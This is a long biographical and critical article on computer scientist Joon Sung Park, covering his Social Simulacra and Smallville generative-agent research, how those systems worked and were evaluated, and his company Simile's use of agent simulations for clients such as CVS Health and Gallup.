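# Joon Sung Park: education, research on generative agents, and present role

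## Education, fellowships and early research up to Social Simulacra (2022)

Joon Sung Park is a computer scientist and the co-founder and chief executive of Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour. His best-known work is on generative agents, his term for software agents that use a language model to simulate how a person behaves. As a doctoral student at Stanford University, he was first author of the 2023 paper on 25 of these agents in a game-like town called Smallville. Before that, he spent several years studying how people interact with algorithms and with one another online.

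Park's field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. His background is in social computing, the part of the field that deals with systems that connect people, such as forums, chat groups and social networks. He used large language models in that work. These are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text, which lets them answer questions and play roles. The text given to a model to direct its output is called a prompt. A prompt may include a persona, a short written description of a person for the model to imitate.

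### Education and awards

Park holds a BA from Swarthmore College and a master's degree in computer science from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where Karrie Karahalios advised him, according to his own short biography in TWIML AI's *Joon Sung Park*. YesPress' *Joon Sung Park*, a profile that cites no sources, dates his time at Swarthmore from 2013 to 2017. He finished at Illinois in May 2020 with the thesis *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*. Stanford admitted him to its PhD programme in computer science that autumn, according to Stanford University's *Joon Sung Park*, and he joined its human-computer interaction and natural language processing groups. His advisers were Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, who later founded Simile with him.

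Park has probably finished his doctorate, but the date is less clear. He was still a graduate student in January 2025, when Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025). YesPress dates the degree to 2025, and a 2026 conference biography, RAISE Summit's *Joon Sung Park*, says he has a Stanford PhD. However, Stanford's own undated profile lists him as a student, and a bibliography from May 2026, the dblp team's *Joon Sung Park 0001* (2026), contains no dissertation. The Stanford profile may be out of date, which would explain most of the conflict. *Lessons from Joon Sung Park*, a second-hand summary of his work, cites "Park's Dissertation", but none of these sources gives its title or the date he submitted it.

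Stanford University lists three fellowships for Park: Siebel Scholar in 2019, the Terry Winograd Fellowship in 2021 and the Microsoft Research PhD Fellowship in 2022. The speaker biography in TEDAI San Francisco's *A Simulation of Human Reality, Powered by AI* instead lists a Stanford School of Engineering Fellowship for 2021. The two 2021 fellowships may be the same award under different names or separate awards.

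Stanford also credits his work with best paper awards at UIST, a conference on user interface software, and CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The UIST award went to the Smallville paper. Stanford does not name the CHI paper, but YesPress dates that award to 2022. If that date is right, the winner was *Jury Learning*, on integrating dissenting voices into machine-learning models, because it is the only CHI paper by Park that dblp lists for that year. Mitchell Gordon was its first author and Park the third of seven, a position that usually goes to a contributor rather than the project's leader.

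### Early papers

In his earliest research, Park questioned the assumption that software should respond as fast as it can. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested whether a delay helps people judge an algorithm's advice. Participants, online and in person, made simple visual judgements with an algorithm's help while the researchers varied its response time. According to *Lessons from Joon Sung Park*, participants in one task, which involved jelly beans, saw the algorithm's estimate and could move their own answer towards it.

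When the advice came slowly, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones less. In interviews after the in-person study, they said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. The effect on bad advice was weaker, though it would matter most in practice. Park and colleagues had in mind decisions such as whether to consider someone for parole, where a delay of a few seconds does little harm and a wrong answer does a lot, but they tested only simple visual tasks. In his master's thesis, Park reports the same findings and argues more broadly that slow interaction gives people time to reflect, which fast interaction takes away.

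The second early paper is closer to Park's later work. In *Random, Messy, Funny, Raw*, Xiao, Metaxa and colleagues (2020) studied "finstas" (a blend of "fake" and "Instagram"), secondary accounts where young people show close friends the emotional or undignified posts they keep off their main account. Park, then still at Illinois, was the third of five authors. The team interviewed finsta users and analysed videos in which YouTube bloggers exposed their own finstas. They concluded that young people cope with growing social pressure by changing what a platform is for and which norms apply on it.

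At Stanford, Park began to study a wider range of subjects. He interned at Microsoft Research with Meredith Ringel Morris and Ece Kamar, according to YesPress. He published two papers with them in 2021, according to dblp, one on how AI data sets represent age and one on collecting AI data from people with disabilities. Morris later co-authored both Social Simulacra and the Smallville paper. In 2022 Park, Joseph Seering and Bernstein published a study measuring how common antisocial behaviour is in online communities, a subject that recurs throughout Social Simulacra.

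Park traces his interest in simulation to his first year at Stanford. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Simulating Humans at Scale*, he recalls working on *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report by many Stanford researchers under Liang's leadership. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can then be put to many different uses; GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was the leading example. Park's task was to think about what kinds of interaction such models would make possible. Colleagues marvelled that a model could sort texts into categories or write simple passages without specific training. Park was less impressed, since designers had long had other ways to get software to do those things. He was struck that the models "can actually encode human behavior", and wondered how far one could push that. YesPress also credits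 him with co-coining the term "foundation model", though he doesn't claim this in the interview.

### How Social Simulacra worked

The first result was a way to test an online community before it has any members. A designer can learn a good deal about a word processor by watching a handful of people use it, but a forum's problems come with size. In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) explain that small trials miss these problems because close-knit testers may never troll each other, a small and similar group posts a narrow range of things, and nobody needs to spell out or enforce the rules. A very large platform can test a change on some of its users, but mostly for small adjustments after launch, and those users may not know they are part of an experiment.

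Their solution was to fill the empty forum with generated text. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of social media, including abuse, so it could reproduce both the good and bad behaviour of a community. The bad behaviour was a defect in most products, but it is useful to a designer who wants to know how a forum might go wrong.

Park and colleagues built the idea into SimReddit, a web tool for people planning a new subreddit (a community on Reddit). The designer wrote a goal for the community, a set of rules and about ten personas, each with a name and a phrase such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". All three inputs affected the result. A persona who liked the street artist Banksy excitedly reported a Banksy at Waterloo station in a forum about modern art, but in a forum about politics it briefly argued that his work makes people think. Rules nudged what the personas wrote. A "bully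 and a troll" in the art forum called impressionist painters "a bunch of melancholic idiots". Under the rule "be kind", the same persona said it disliked them but could see why others might like them.

The team used the 2020 version of GPT-3, which, unlike later models, had no extra training in following instructions. Park told Sequoia Capital that the system was "very janky" and needed odd tricks in the prompts. These tricks all relied on GPT-3's one reliable ability, continuing a text in a likely way.

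SimReddit first had GPT-3 extend the designer's list of ten personas with similar ones, up to a thousand by default. For a forum on international affairs, GPT-3 added "Maddie Green, IR professor at a state university" to a list of diplomats, professors and students. The interface had no field for race or gender, because earlier research on personas had recommended describing behaviour instead, to avoid stereotypes.

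SimReddit then generated the opening posts. For each one, it composed a prompt that looked like a fragment of a web page. In Park and colleagues' example, the prompt described Layla Li as a college student training to be a social worker, said that her comments were not trolling or anti-therapy, and stated that she had posted the following headline to a forum about psychotherapy. The prompt ended with an HTML tag marking the start of a headline, and a label inside the tag repeated the topic and the rules. The most likely continuation was a headline that fitted the label, followed by a closing tag, at which point SimReddit stopped the model.

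SimReddit generated replies in the same way, except that the prompt contained the conversation so far and a description of the next speaker. To vary the length of threads, it drew a probability for each thread from a bell curve centred on 0.65, then added each further reply with that probability, up to about eight. Half the time the next speaker was a new persona, and otherwise it was someone already in the thread. GPT-3 could take in only about 8,000 characters at once, so SimReddit cut the oldest text from long conversations.

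Two further functions let the designer explore alternatives. With WhatIf, the designer picked a comment and specified who should answer it, for instance a troll, or wrote a moderator's warning and read the troll's response. This required little more than swapping the persona in the reply prompt. Multiverse regenerated a conversation or the whole community with slightly more random word choices, so that the designer saw several versions of events. Park and colleagues insisted that designers look at a range of possibilities rather than trust the first one, because they did not think any model could predict how a particular community would turn out.

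### What the two evaluations found

For the first test, the team chose 50 subreddits created on or after 11 June 2020, GPT-3's release date, so that they could not have been in the model's training data. The team used SimReddit to generate conversations for each subreddit from its stated goal and rules. Participants first browsed the real subreddit, then saw one real and one made-up conversation and picked the one they thought was real, 100 times over. Someone who guessed would be wrong about half the time. The 200 participants were split into four groups of 50, which differed only in where the made-up conversations came from.

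Participants were wrong 41% of the time when telling SimReddit's conversations from real ones, but only 32% of the time when paid crowdworkers had written the imitations from the same goals and rules. GPT-3's conversations therefore passed for real more often than the crowdworkers' did. Park and colleagues conclude that participants often could not tell the difference. That is fair, but 59% correct is still clearly better than guessing, and the crowdworkers were a weak comparison because they were strangers taking turns writing in a shared document.

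The other two groups saw conversations from reduced versions of SimReddit. When the team left the community's goal and rules out of the prompts, the error rate fell to 21%. When they left out the personas, it fell only to 33% or 34% (the paper's text and table differ by a point), about the level of the crowdworkers. Most of the realism therefore came from including the goal and rules. The personas, which Park would develop into agents over the following years, made a smaller but statistically significant difference.

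Some of the output was odd. In one post that opened a thread, the writer claimed to have been drugged when sharing an article on Facebook. GPT-3's training had ended before the pandemic, and when the team asked it what COVID-19 was, it produced an amendment to the constitution of the "Federated States of Brazil". Even so, for a forum about COVID vaccines, it generated a user who discouraged others from getting vaccinated, which is behavior a moderator there would want to anticipate.

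In the second evaluation, 16 people with experience designing or moderating online communities used SimReddit to plan a subreddit they wished existed. Each drafted a design, read the generated community while thinking aloud, revised the draft and read a new version. Thirteen had found it hard to picture success or failure in advance. Nine had ethical objections to testing designs on real people, and three recalled past communities whose rules they had written only after harm had occurred.

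All 16 participants saw something they had not expected, and 15 changed their designs. One, planning a forum for events in Pittsburgh, had imagined lists of events but found personas looking for company to go sightseeing, and thought this worth encouraging. Another, whose forum on international affairs already had a rule against misinformation, read a generated post about Russian troops in Ukraine and realised that organised trolling could still get in. WhatIf was useful for planning moderation. One participant wrote a warning to a troll who had mocked a beginner at programming, and SimReddit generated three reactions, in which the troll apologised, sneered at the whole community, or insisted on having only told the truth. The participant decided to let the first troll stay for the moment, ban the second permanently and ban the third temporarily, and thought the plan worth sharing with other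 moderators.

Designers, including some from minority groups, used the tool to identify harassment that their rules did not yet cover. One designer, who was planning a forum for non-fiction books, saw that members could attack non-English speakers by recommending white supremacist literature.

This is good evidence that designers found the tool helpful, but weaker evidence that it improved their communities. No comparison group worked from a checklist of common problems or simply reviewed its own drafts, so designers might have made some of the revisions anyway. Park and colleagues suggest that generated posts jog a designer's memory better than a checklist would, but they did not test this. They also did not measure how much a new rule changed the generated behaviour, though they give examples and report that ten of the 16 designers were pleased with the second version. Both evaluations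 tested whether the generated content was plausible, and neither compared a simulated community with what later happened in the real one. The designers seem to have understood this, since 14 called the conversations generally realistic and 15 also pointed to things in them that real people would be unlikely to write.

Park and colleagues also warn that designers who have dealt with every problem in the simulation may feel safer than they should, because GPT-3 may never have generated the worst one. The team also notes that women and minorities are often silenced online, and a model trained on online text may leave them out again. Someone could also use the same technique to flood a real forum with fake members, so the team wanted to limit access to vetted designers and keep a central log of everything the tool generated.

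Each persona was a name and a phrase, and it carried nothing over from one thread to another. Within a thread, the only record was the conversation text in the prompt, which SimReddit cut when it grew too long. A persona could not hold a grudge or change its mind from one day to the next, so the tool could show a community's conversations but not how the community changed over time. Park told Sequoia Capital that agents able to reason about their memories were not really possible with the GPT-3 of that time, but became possible once language models had been trained to follow instructions.

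## Generative agents: the simulated town of Smallville (2023)

Park's next project gave simulated characters a memory. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes how the 25 agents of Smallville go to work, discuss an election and hold a party. Park's co-authors were Joseph O'Brien, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein of Stanford, Carrie Cai of Google Research and Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind. The team posted a draft in April 2023 and published the paper at UIST that autumn. It won one of the three best paper awards that year, according to UIST's archive.

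The aim was believability, meaning that observers find a character's behaviour convincing. Researchers had pursued this for about four decades. In most games, including The Sims, which inspired Smallville, programmers write rules for what a character does in each situation, but nobody can write enough rules to cover ordinary life. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error, had produced superhuman players of StarCraft and Dota 2, but an ordinary day has no score to maximise. Park said in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) that the field had given up on the goal about ten years earlier because it was too difficult.

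He thought language models could revive it, but he is cautious about the vocabulary. He explained in PC Gamer's *The lead researcher behind those Sims-like 'generative agents'* that when his team writes that an agent "plans" or "reflects", they mean it in the way that Mickey Mouse plans a tea party.

### Why the agents needed a memory

Klaus Mueller, one of the agents, is a student. Suppose someone gives a language model his description and asks what he should do at 12 pm. Eating lunch is a sensible answer, but it is just as sensible at 12:30 and 1 pm, so Klaus eats lunch three times, which is implausible even though each choice is plausible at the time.

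The team could not fit everything Klaus had done into the prompt. They used the gpt3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT, and Park told PC Gamer that its prompt could not hold even an hour of an agent's experience. Summarising the whole record did not work well either. When the team asked Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the town's cafe, what she was passionate about, the model working from a summary produced bland remarks about events, projects and cleanliness. Given a few well-chosen memories instead, it produced an answer that included making people feel welcome and the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

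Choosing those memories was the main technical problem. Each agent starts with a paragraph that the team wrote about its job, character and relationships, and the software stores each phrase as a memory. It then adds observations to the memory stream, a time-stamped list in plain language of everything the agent has experienced. The observations include the agent's own actions, what nearby agents are doing and the state of objects, such as a cup that is "idle".

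Whenever an agent has to act or speak, the software scores every memory in three ways:

- **Recency** is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. A memory that keeps proving useful therefore stays fresh.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory is new. In the team's examples, cleaning a room gets 2 and asking a crush out on a date gets 8.
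- **Relevance** measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The model turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the software calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher the more nearly they point in the same direction.

The software rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds the scores with equal weight and puts as many of the top memories into the prompt as will fit. In an invented example, a friend asks Maria about her plans for Valentine's Day, and Maria has only three memories. Each cell gives the raw score and then the rescaled one.

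| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria ate toast for breakfast | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Isabella invited Maria to a party | 24 | 0.887 → 0.72 | 6 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.35 |
| A college accepted Maria | 100 | 0.606 → 0.00 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 1.17 |

The invitation ranks first, although the breakfast is more recent and the college place is more important. Without rescaling, recency would hardly affect the order in a two-day simulation, because a whole day reduces the raw recency score by only about 11%.

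### Reflection and planning

Agents need more than a list of events to answer some questions. The team asked Klaus which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. With observations alone, he picked Wolfgang, his dorm neighbour, because the two had interacted most often, though only in passing.

Park and colleagues therefore added reflections, which are general conclusions that the model draws from an agent's memories. The software keeps a running sum of the importance scores of recent events and starts a reflection when the sum passes 150, which happened two or three times a day. It gives the model the agent's 100 latest memories and prompts it for the three most salient questions they could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. It then retrieves memories for each question and prompts the model for five insights, along with the memories that support each one. One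 such insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The software stores the insights in the memory stream, so later reflections can build on earlier ones. With reflections about his own research and Maria's, Klaus chose Maria.

Planning keeps agents from repeating activities such as lunch. With a plan, the agent Klaus eats once, at the cafe, and is in the library by 1 pm. Each morning the model receives a description of the agent and a summary of the previous day, and it writes an outline of the new day in five to eight parts. Eddy Lin, a music student, has classes from 10 am and works on a composition from 1 pm to 5 pm. The model divides these blocks into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, such as a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. The system also stores plans in the memory stream.

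Agents can also depart from their plans. At each step of the game, the software uses the model to determine whether an agent should react to its new observations. In the team's example, John comes home early and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The software retrieves what John knows about Eddy, including that he likes to walk while thinking about music, and uses the model to generate a possible reaction, which is to ask Eddy about his composition. The software then rewrites the rest of John's plan and generates the conversation one line at a time, using each speaker's memories and the dialogue so far.

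A user can intervene in the same plain language. When the team changed the status of Isabella's stove to "burning", she turned it off and remade her breakfast. A user can also speak as an agent's "inner voice", which the agent tends to treat as an instruction. When a user told John in this way to run for office, he shared the news of his candidacy with his wife and son.

### The interview test

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team interviewed the agents after two game days. They wrote 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflection. They recruited 100 evaluators online, who each watched a replay of one agent's life and had access to its memory stream. For one question from each category, each evaluator then ranked five answers by believability. One answer came from the full system, three from versions without some types of memory, and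 one from a crowdworker playing the agent.

The team converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed to rate players on Xbox Live. A condition with a higher rating tends to rank above those with lower ratings.

| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
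| No observation, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. Observations made the largest difference, 4.4 points, and plans the smallest, 1.2. However, an interview is a poor test of planning, because a single answer can't show whether an agent would eat lunch three times.

Every version drew on memories from a run of the full system. Park and colleagues argue that this understates the differences, because a town of weaker agents would have done worse from the start. That is reasonable, but the set-up may also have favoured the full system. The evaluators could read the agent's reflections and plans, so an answer that used them may have looked more correct.

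The team reports an effect size, Cohen's d, of 8.16, "or eight standard deviations", between the full system and the version that had no memory, but this figure should be treated with caution. Cohen's d normally divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores, and a d of 0.8 already counts as large. The team used TrueSkill's sigma as the spread, which Microsoft Research describes as the system's uncertainty about a player's rating. That uncertainty usually shrinks as the player completes more matches, so adding evaluators would tend to raise this d even if the answers were no more convincing. The figure is also hard to reproduce, since the usual formula gives about 12.2 from the printed ratings. The rankings do show that evaluators preferred the full system, but 8.16 is not a standard measure of how strong that preference was.

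The test also does not show that the agents are more believable than people. For each agent, one crowdworker watched the replay, looked through the memory stream and answered in character. Park checked the answers to only one question for basic quality, and the team replaced four workers' sets of answers. The team presents the workers' answers as a baseline for basic competence, not as the best that humans can do.

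The judges' reliability is also open to some doubt. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies that simulate social behaviour with language models. They warn that crowdworkers' judgements can be unreliable and that some workers may use language models themselves.

### Two days in the town

The second evaluation covered the town as a whole. The team let all 25 agents interact for two game days, then asked each one whether it knew about the party and who was running for mayor. The number of agents who knew about the party had risen from one to 13, and the number who knew about Sam Moore's candidacy from one to eight. For every "yes," the researchers found the source conversation in the agent's memory stream, so none of these agents had made up its answer.

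The agents also got to know each other. Network density, the share of all possible pairs in which both agents said they knew of each other, rose from 0.167 to 0.74. In a town of 25 agents, that is an increase from about 50 pairs to 222 out of a possible 300. Knowing of another agent is a weak standard for a relationship.

Five of the 12 agents who received Isabella's invitation came to the party. When the team interviewed the other seven, three cited conflicts, including Rajiv, a painter busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had not included the party in their plans for the day.

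The researchers had given Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at the cafe from 5 pm to 7 pm, written into Maria's description that she had a crush on Klaus, and made Sam a candidate. They did not tell Isabella whom to invite, or tell anyone to spread the news or attend. Isabella asked Maria to help decorate the cafe, and that night Maria invited Klaus, who went to the party with her. Park told PC Gamer that the team had not expected Maria to ask him out.

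It is less clear how much of this arose from the agents' interactions. A language model's training text includes many accounts of Valentine's Day parties, and a woman inviting her crush to one is a familiar story. Larooij and Törnberg raise a similar problem for the whole field, which is that what looks like a new social pattern may be the model repeating patterns from its training text. The memory system still mattered, since an agent had to hear about the party, remember the invitation and act on it at the right hour. But the figures come from one run, and the team did not compare them with how news spreads in a real town.

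### What went wrong

Many of the errors were failures of memory. Rajiv said he had not been following the election, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Another agent, Tom, remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at a party but was unsure whether there was a party, because the software had retrieved his memory of the planned discussion and not his memory of the party itself.

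Agents rarely invented whole events, but they did embellish. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for office, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, though nobody had told her this. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, which is by the 18th-century economist of the same name.

Other errors occurred because the agents lacked information about places. Some entered shops after they had closed at 5 pm, or walked into an occupied dorm bathroom because they assumed it had room for several people, as dorm bathrooms usually do. The team thought clearer descriptions, such as "one-person bathroom", would fix this. As agents learned about more places, they also made odder choices about where to go, and several started having lunch at the bar.

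The agents' politeness was harder to correct. Mei greeted her husband, John, formally and ended their chats by telling him it had been good talking to him, as always. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and later said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the politeness came from the extra training that makes ChatGPT follow instructions and behave well. The same training removed some of the bad behaviour that had been useful in Social Simulacra. Park told PC Gamer that believable people sometimes argue, and that one researcher should not decide whether anyone should build models to produce toxic behaviour for simulations.

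The simulation was also slow and expensive. Two game days took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars in language model fees.

### Ethical warnings

In the paper, Park and colleagues discuss how people might misuse generative agents or rely on them too much. Their first concern is that people may form one-sided emotional relationships with agents even when they know the agents are software. The team wants agents to disclose that they are software, and developers to ensure that agents do not, for instance, return a user's declaration of love. Park told PC Gamer that the team drew on science fiction for some of these risks because they found no academic literature to cite.

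The team also worries about deepfakes, misinformation and persuasion tailored to an individual. In his interview with Stanford HAI, Park predicted that agents would mainly make disinformation spread faster, by making it seem to come from a trusted, humanlike source. As with SimReddit, the team recommends keeping a log, this time of all the agents' inputs and outputs. They admit that a log cannot prevent misuse, but they expect the risk of exposure to discourage it. They also suggest that the effort of building such a system, which took them about a year, may deter some people, but this is a weak safeguard because the team published its code.

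Another risk is that designers will consult agents instead of people. The team writes that agents "should never be a substitute for real human input". It would use them early in a project, when participants are hard to find, or to test ideas that would be risky to try on real people. The team also repeats its earlier warning that language models may represent marginalised groups poorly.

### Believable but not necessarily accurate

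Park told Stanford HAI that game companies and start-ups showed enormous interest after the draft appeared. Larooij and Törnberg credit the study with setting off rapid growth in social simulation with language models.

Park was more interested in social science than in games. He cited the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed in 1971 that even a slight preference for neighbours of one's own race can segregate a whole community. Schelling modelled people as dots on a grid that followed a simple rule, and Park hoped that generative agents could bring back some of the complexity Schelling had to leave out.

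A game character only has to convince the player, but a social scientist or policymaker needs to know whether real people would behave as the agents do. An agent can be convincing and still be wrong about what people would do, and a fluent answer may make the mistake harder to notice. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that researchers have not yet shown that this realistic-looking behaviour matches that of real individuals and groups.

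Smallville could not settle the question because its residents were fictional, so there was no real Isabella to compare with the simulated one.

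## Simile: the company he runs and what he says simulation can do

Park is now chief executive of Simile, which sells companies simulations of their customers. In *Simulation*, a Latent Space podcast interview from the summer of 2026, he said his co-founders are Bernstein and Liang, who are still Stanford professors, and Lainie Yallen, who handles the business side. Toolradar, a software directory, lists Liang as chief scientist and Bernstein as chief product officer. Simile had about 60 employees at the time of the interview, and Park said nearly a fifth of them were former lab mates.

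Park told Sequoia Capital that the company began with unexpected requests. After the Smallville paper, social scientists asked to run their experiments on his software. Then executives of large companies, some of whom had seen the demo while visiting Stanford, asked whether simulations could answer questions about their markets. Within about six months he was convinced that simulation could be a business, but he first wanted to know whether the simulations were accurate.

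That was a reason for a study, first posted in 2024, in which he and his colleagues used interviews to build agents of 1,052 real people. The agents matched the people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Park said this result made him comfortable offering simulations to customers. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, points out that the 85% figure does not mean Simile can predict 85% of purchases or votes. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) adds that the right baseline is unclear, because anyone who knows the most common answers to a survey will do much better than chance.

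In February 2026, Simile announced in *The Simulation Company* that it had raised $100 million in a round led by Index Ventures. Less than six months later, it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. Dina notes that the 85–99% accuracy Simile advertises is the company's own figure.

### How CVS Health uses it

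The American pharmacy chain CVS Health has published more about its work with Simile than any other customer. Sri Narasimhan, who leads customer research there, had read Park's paper on real people, and his cousin knew Park.

A project starts when a customer names the people it wants to understand. Simile recruits some of them through survey companies, with their consent and for a reward, and collects information about them. Park described the problem to Sequoia Capital as choosing the best questions to ask a stranger in 15 minutes. Simile is training an AI interviewer to learn as much as possible as quickly as possible. For simpler facts and opinions, the company uses ordinary surveys. It then builds an agent for each person, which the customer can question online.

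By March 2026 CVS had more than 100,000 of these agents, which it calls "agentic twins", according to IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (2026). CVS's most detailed example concerns patients who stop taking prescribed medicine. In CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management*, Narasimhan says the company already knew that a good pharmacy experience made patients more likely to keep taking their medicine, but not which parts of the experience mattered most.

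His team first checked that the agents reproduced patterns from earlier research. It then gave them a MaxDiff survey, in which respondents pick the most and least important items from short lists, so they cannot rate everything as important. The agents ranked trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly highest, followed by convenience, such as easy refills. When questioned, agents representing patients who were not taking their medicine mentioned confusing instructions and anxiety about when to refill. CVS says the work took hours instead of weeks.

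It is harder to tell whether the answers were right. Narasimhan told IT Brew that the simulations are 85–95% accurate compared with traditional studies, but he did not explain how CVS calculates this. The white paper mentions agreement of "up to 95%" with findings CVS already had. CVS adjusts its agents using old survey responses and test results, and it does not say whether these included the findings the agents later reproduced. If they did, the agents may have repeated what CVS had given them. CVS says the simulations anticipated some new results, which would be better evidence, but it gives no details. It also does not report that more real patients now take their medicine. CVS is not a neutral judge, because its venture capital arm has invested in Simile.

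CVS still uses live studies for high-stakes choices, and Narasimhan told Fierce Healthcare's *A look at how CVS is leaning on 'agentic twins'* that his team may go back to real consumers when an agent gives an odd answer. Ricardo Mayerhofer, co-founder of another digital-twin company, raised a privacy risk in IT Brew, asking what a firm could infer from an agent about the real person's habits, plans or weaknesses.

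### Gallup's tests

The polling company Gallup is a partner of Simile and is also testing its method. Marlar and Ritter write in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's US panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025. Gallup recruits this panel by random sampling, which makes it more representative than a group of volunteers. Gallup builds agents from the interviews and survey answers, then compares the agents' responses with those of panel members.

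The early results were close enough for Gallup to continue, especially on questions near the interview topics, but Marlar and Ritter give no figures. Gallup still wants to know how fast accuracy falls as questions move away from those topics, and how soon an agent goes out of date. It will not use simulated answers in its published estimates. Simile was less cautious, describing the platform built on Gallup's panel as "empirically validated" in an early 2026 version of its website.

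### Training on 210 experiments

Park has also co-written published research on training models to simulate people. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu, Park and Bernstein, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a data set of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The experiments came from a US programme that runs studies on nationally representative samples.

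Each entry contains a participant's demographic details, what they read, a question and their answer. In one example, a participant reads a headline about Americans' lack of savings and then rates their worry about the economy from 1 to 7. The team fine-tuned two small open models, training them further on this data to predict the answers. They used 170 experiments for training and kept the other 40 for testing.

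The main measure was the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated answers. This is the average distance the simulated answers would have to move along a scale from 0 to 1 for their distribution to match the real one. The table gives the main results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Source of the answers | Distance from real answers (lower is better) | Accuracy for individuals |
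|---|---|---|
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen before training | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen before training, prompted to reason | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Qwen after training | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Random resamples of the real answers | 0.125 | – |

Training brought Qwen's predictions 26% closer to the real distributions on experiments it had never seen. Before training, it had done no better than an even spread. The trained model was also 13% closer than GPT-4o, but that gap shrank to about 6% when the team gave GPT-4o five people's answers to a similar question.

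Accuracy for individuals fell at the same time. When opinions vary widely, the safest guess for any one person is near the middle, but a set of such guesses doesn't reproduce the spread of real answers. A different training method, which contrasted people who gave different answers, raised individual accuracy to 74.0% but matched the real distribution less closely, at 0.181. Park told Latent Space that the reported results were geared more towards individuals, but the paper's headline gains are for groups.

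Training helped most when the data included part of the same experiment. When the team trained the smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on three-quarters of the experimental conditions (the different versions participants saw) and tested it on the rest, the distance fell by 71%. A company with years of its own market research may therefore gain more than one studying something entirely new.

SocSci210 may also explain a figure in CVS's publicity. CVS says its agents draw on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 people across more than 200 scenarios, which matches the data set's totals. If these are the same data, the 400,000 people were participants in academic experiments, not CVS customers. However, Narasimhan told IT Brew that the responses came from AI-moderated interviews, which does not fit this explanation. Park says Simile does not sell the model from the paper, but the company could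 still use the data.

### Rational models and irrational people

Park thinks simulation needs its own models because the leading AI companies train theirs to be rational and to solve problems with right answers, while people have tastes and make mistakes. He told Latent Space that he used to walk about 40 minutes home from Stanford because it helped him think. A model asked for the best way home would probably suggest an Uber or a bus.

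He told Sequoia Capital that, for this reason, simulations of people have stopped improving as models grow. SocSci210 supports the weaker claim that a small model trained on human answers can beat a more capable general one. To show a plateau, the team would have had to give several generations of models the same test, but GPT-4o was the only leading commercial model they tested. Prompting the models that hadn't been trained on human answers to reason also brought their answers closer to the human distributions, so better reasoning does not necessarily make a model worse at simulating people.

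Park told Latent Space that he puts the leading models at 50–60% for the general population and as low as 20–30% for unusual groups, against 85% for Simile, but he did not say what the percentages measure. He also sees early signs that Simile's models improve predictably with more human data and computing power. In SocSci210, the gains levelled off after about 10% of the participants' data, which Kolluri and colleagues attribute to the small size of their models.

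### What people say and what they do

Park also objects that language models learn mainly from what people say online, which may differ from what they do. Simile therefore collects data such as purchase records and runs experiments in which choices have consequences. For instance, participants might shop in an online store and receive whatever they buy. Park values randomised experiments most because they show what changes a decision. He told Latent Space that a company gains little from hearing that its sales will fall unless it also learns how to prevent the fall.

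The reasoning is sound, but there is little published evidence that the method works. Park's team revised the study of 1,052 people in 2026 and found that giving agents richer self-reports (more of what people said about themselves) did not improve their predictions of choices with real money at stake. This is awkward for Simile, because Park told Sequoia Capital that people's life stories help link their attitudes to their behaviour. Purchase records and experiments might succeed where self-reports failed. SocSci210 can't settle this because its data are ratings and yes-or-no answers, and people who say they would buy a product may never do so.

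The same gap affects the CVS study. An agent may say that trust matters most to a patient who actually skips refills because of the cost or forgets them. CVS writes that its simulations showed which reminders and benefits increased the intention to refill, but people may not do what they say they intend to do.

### When a simulation is accurate enough

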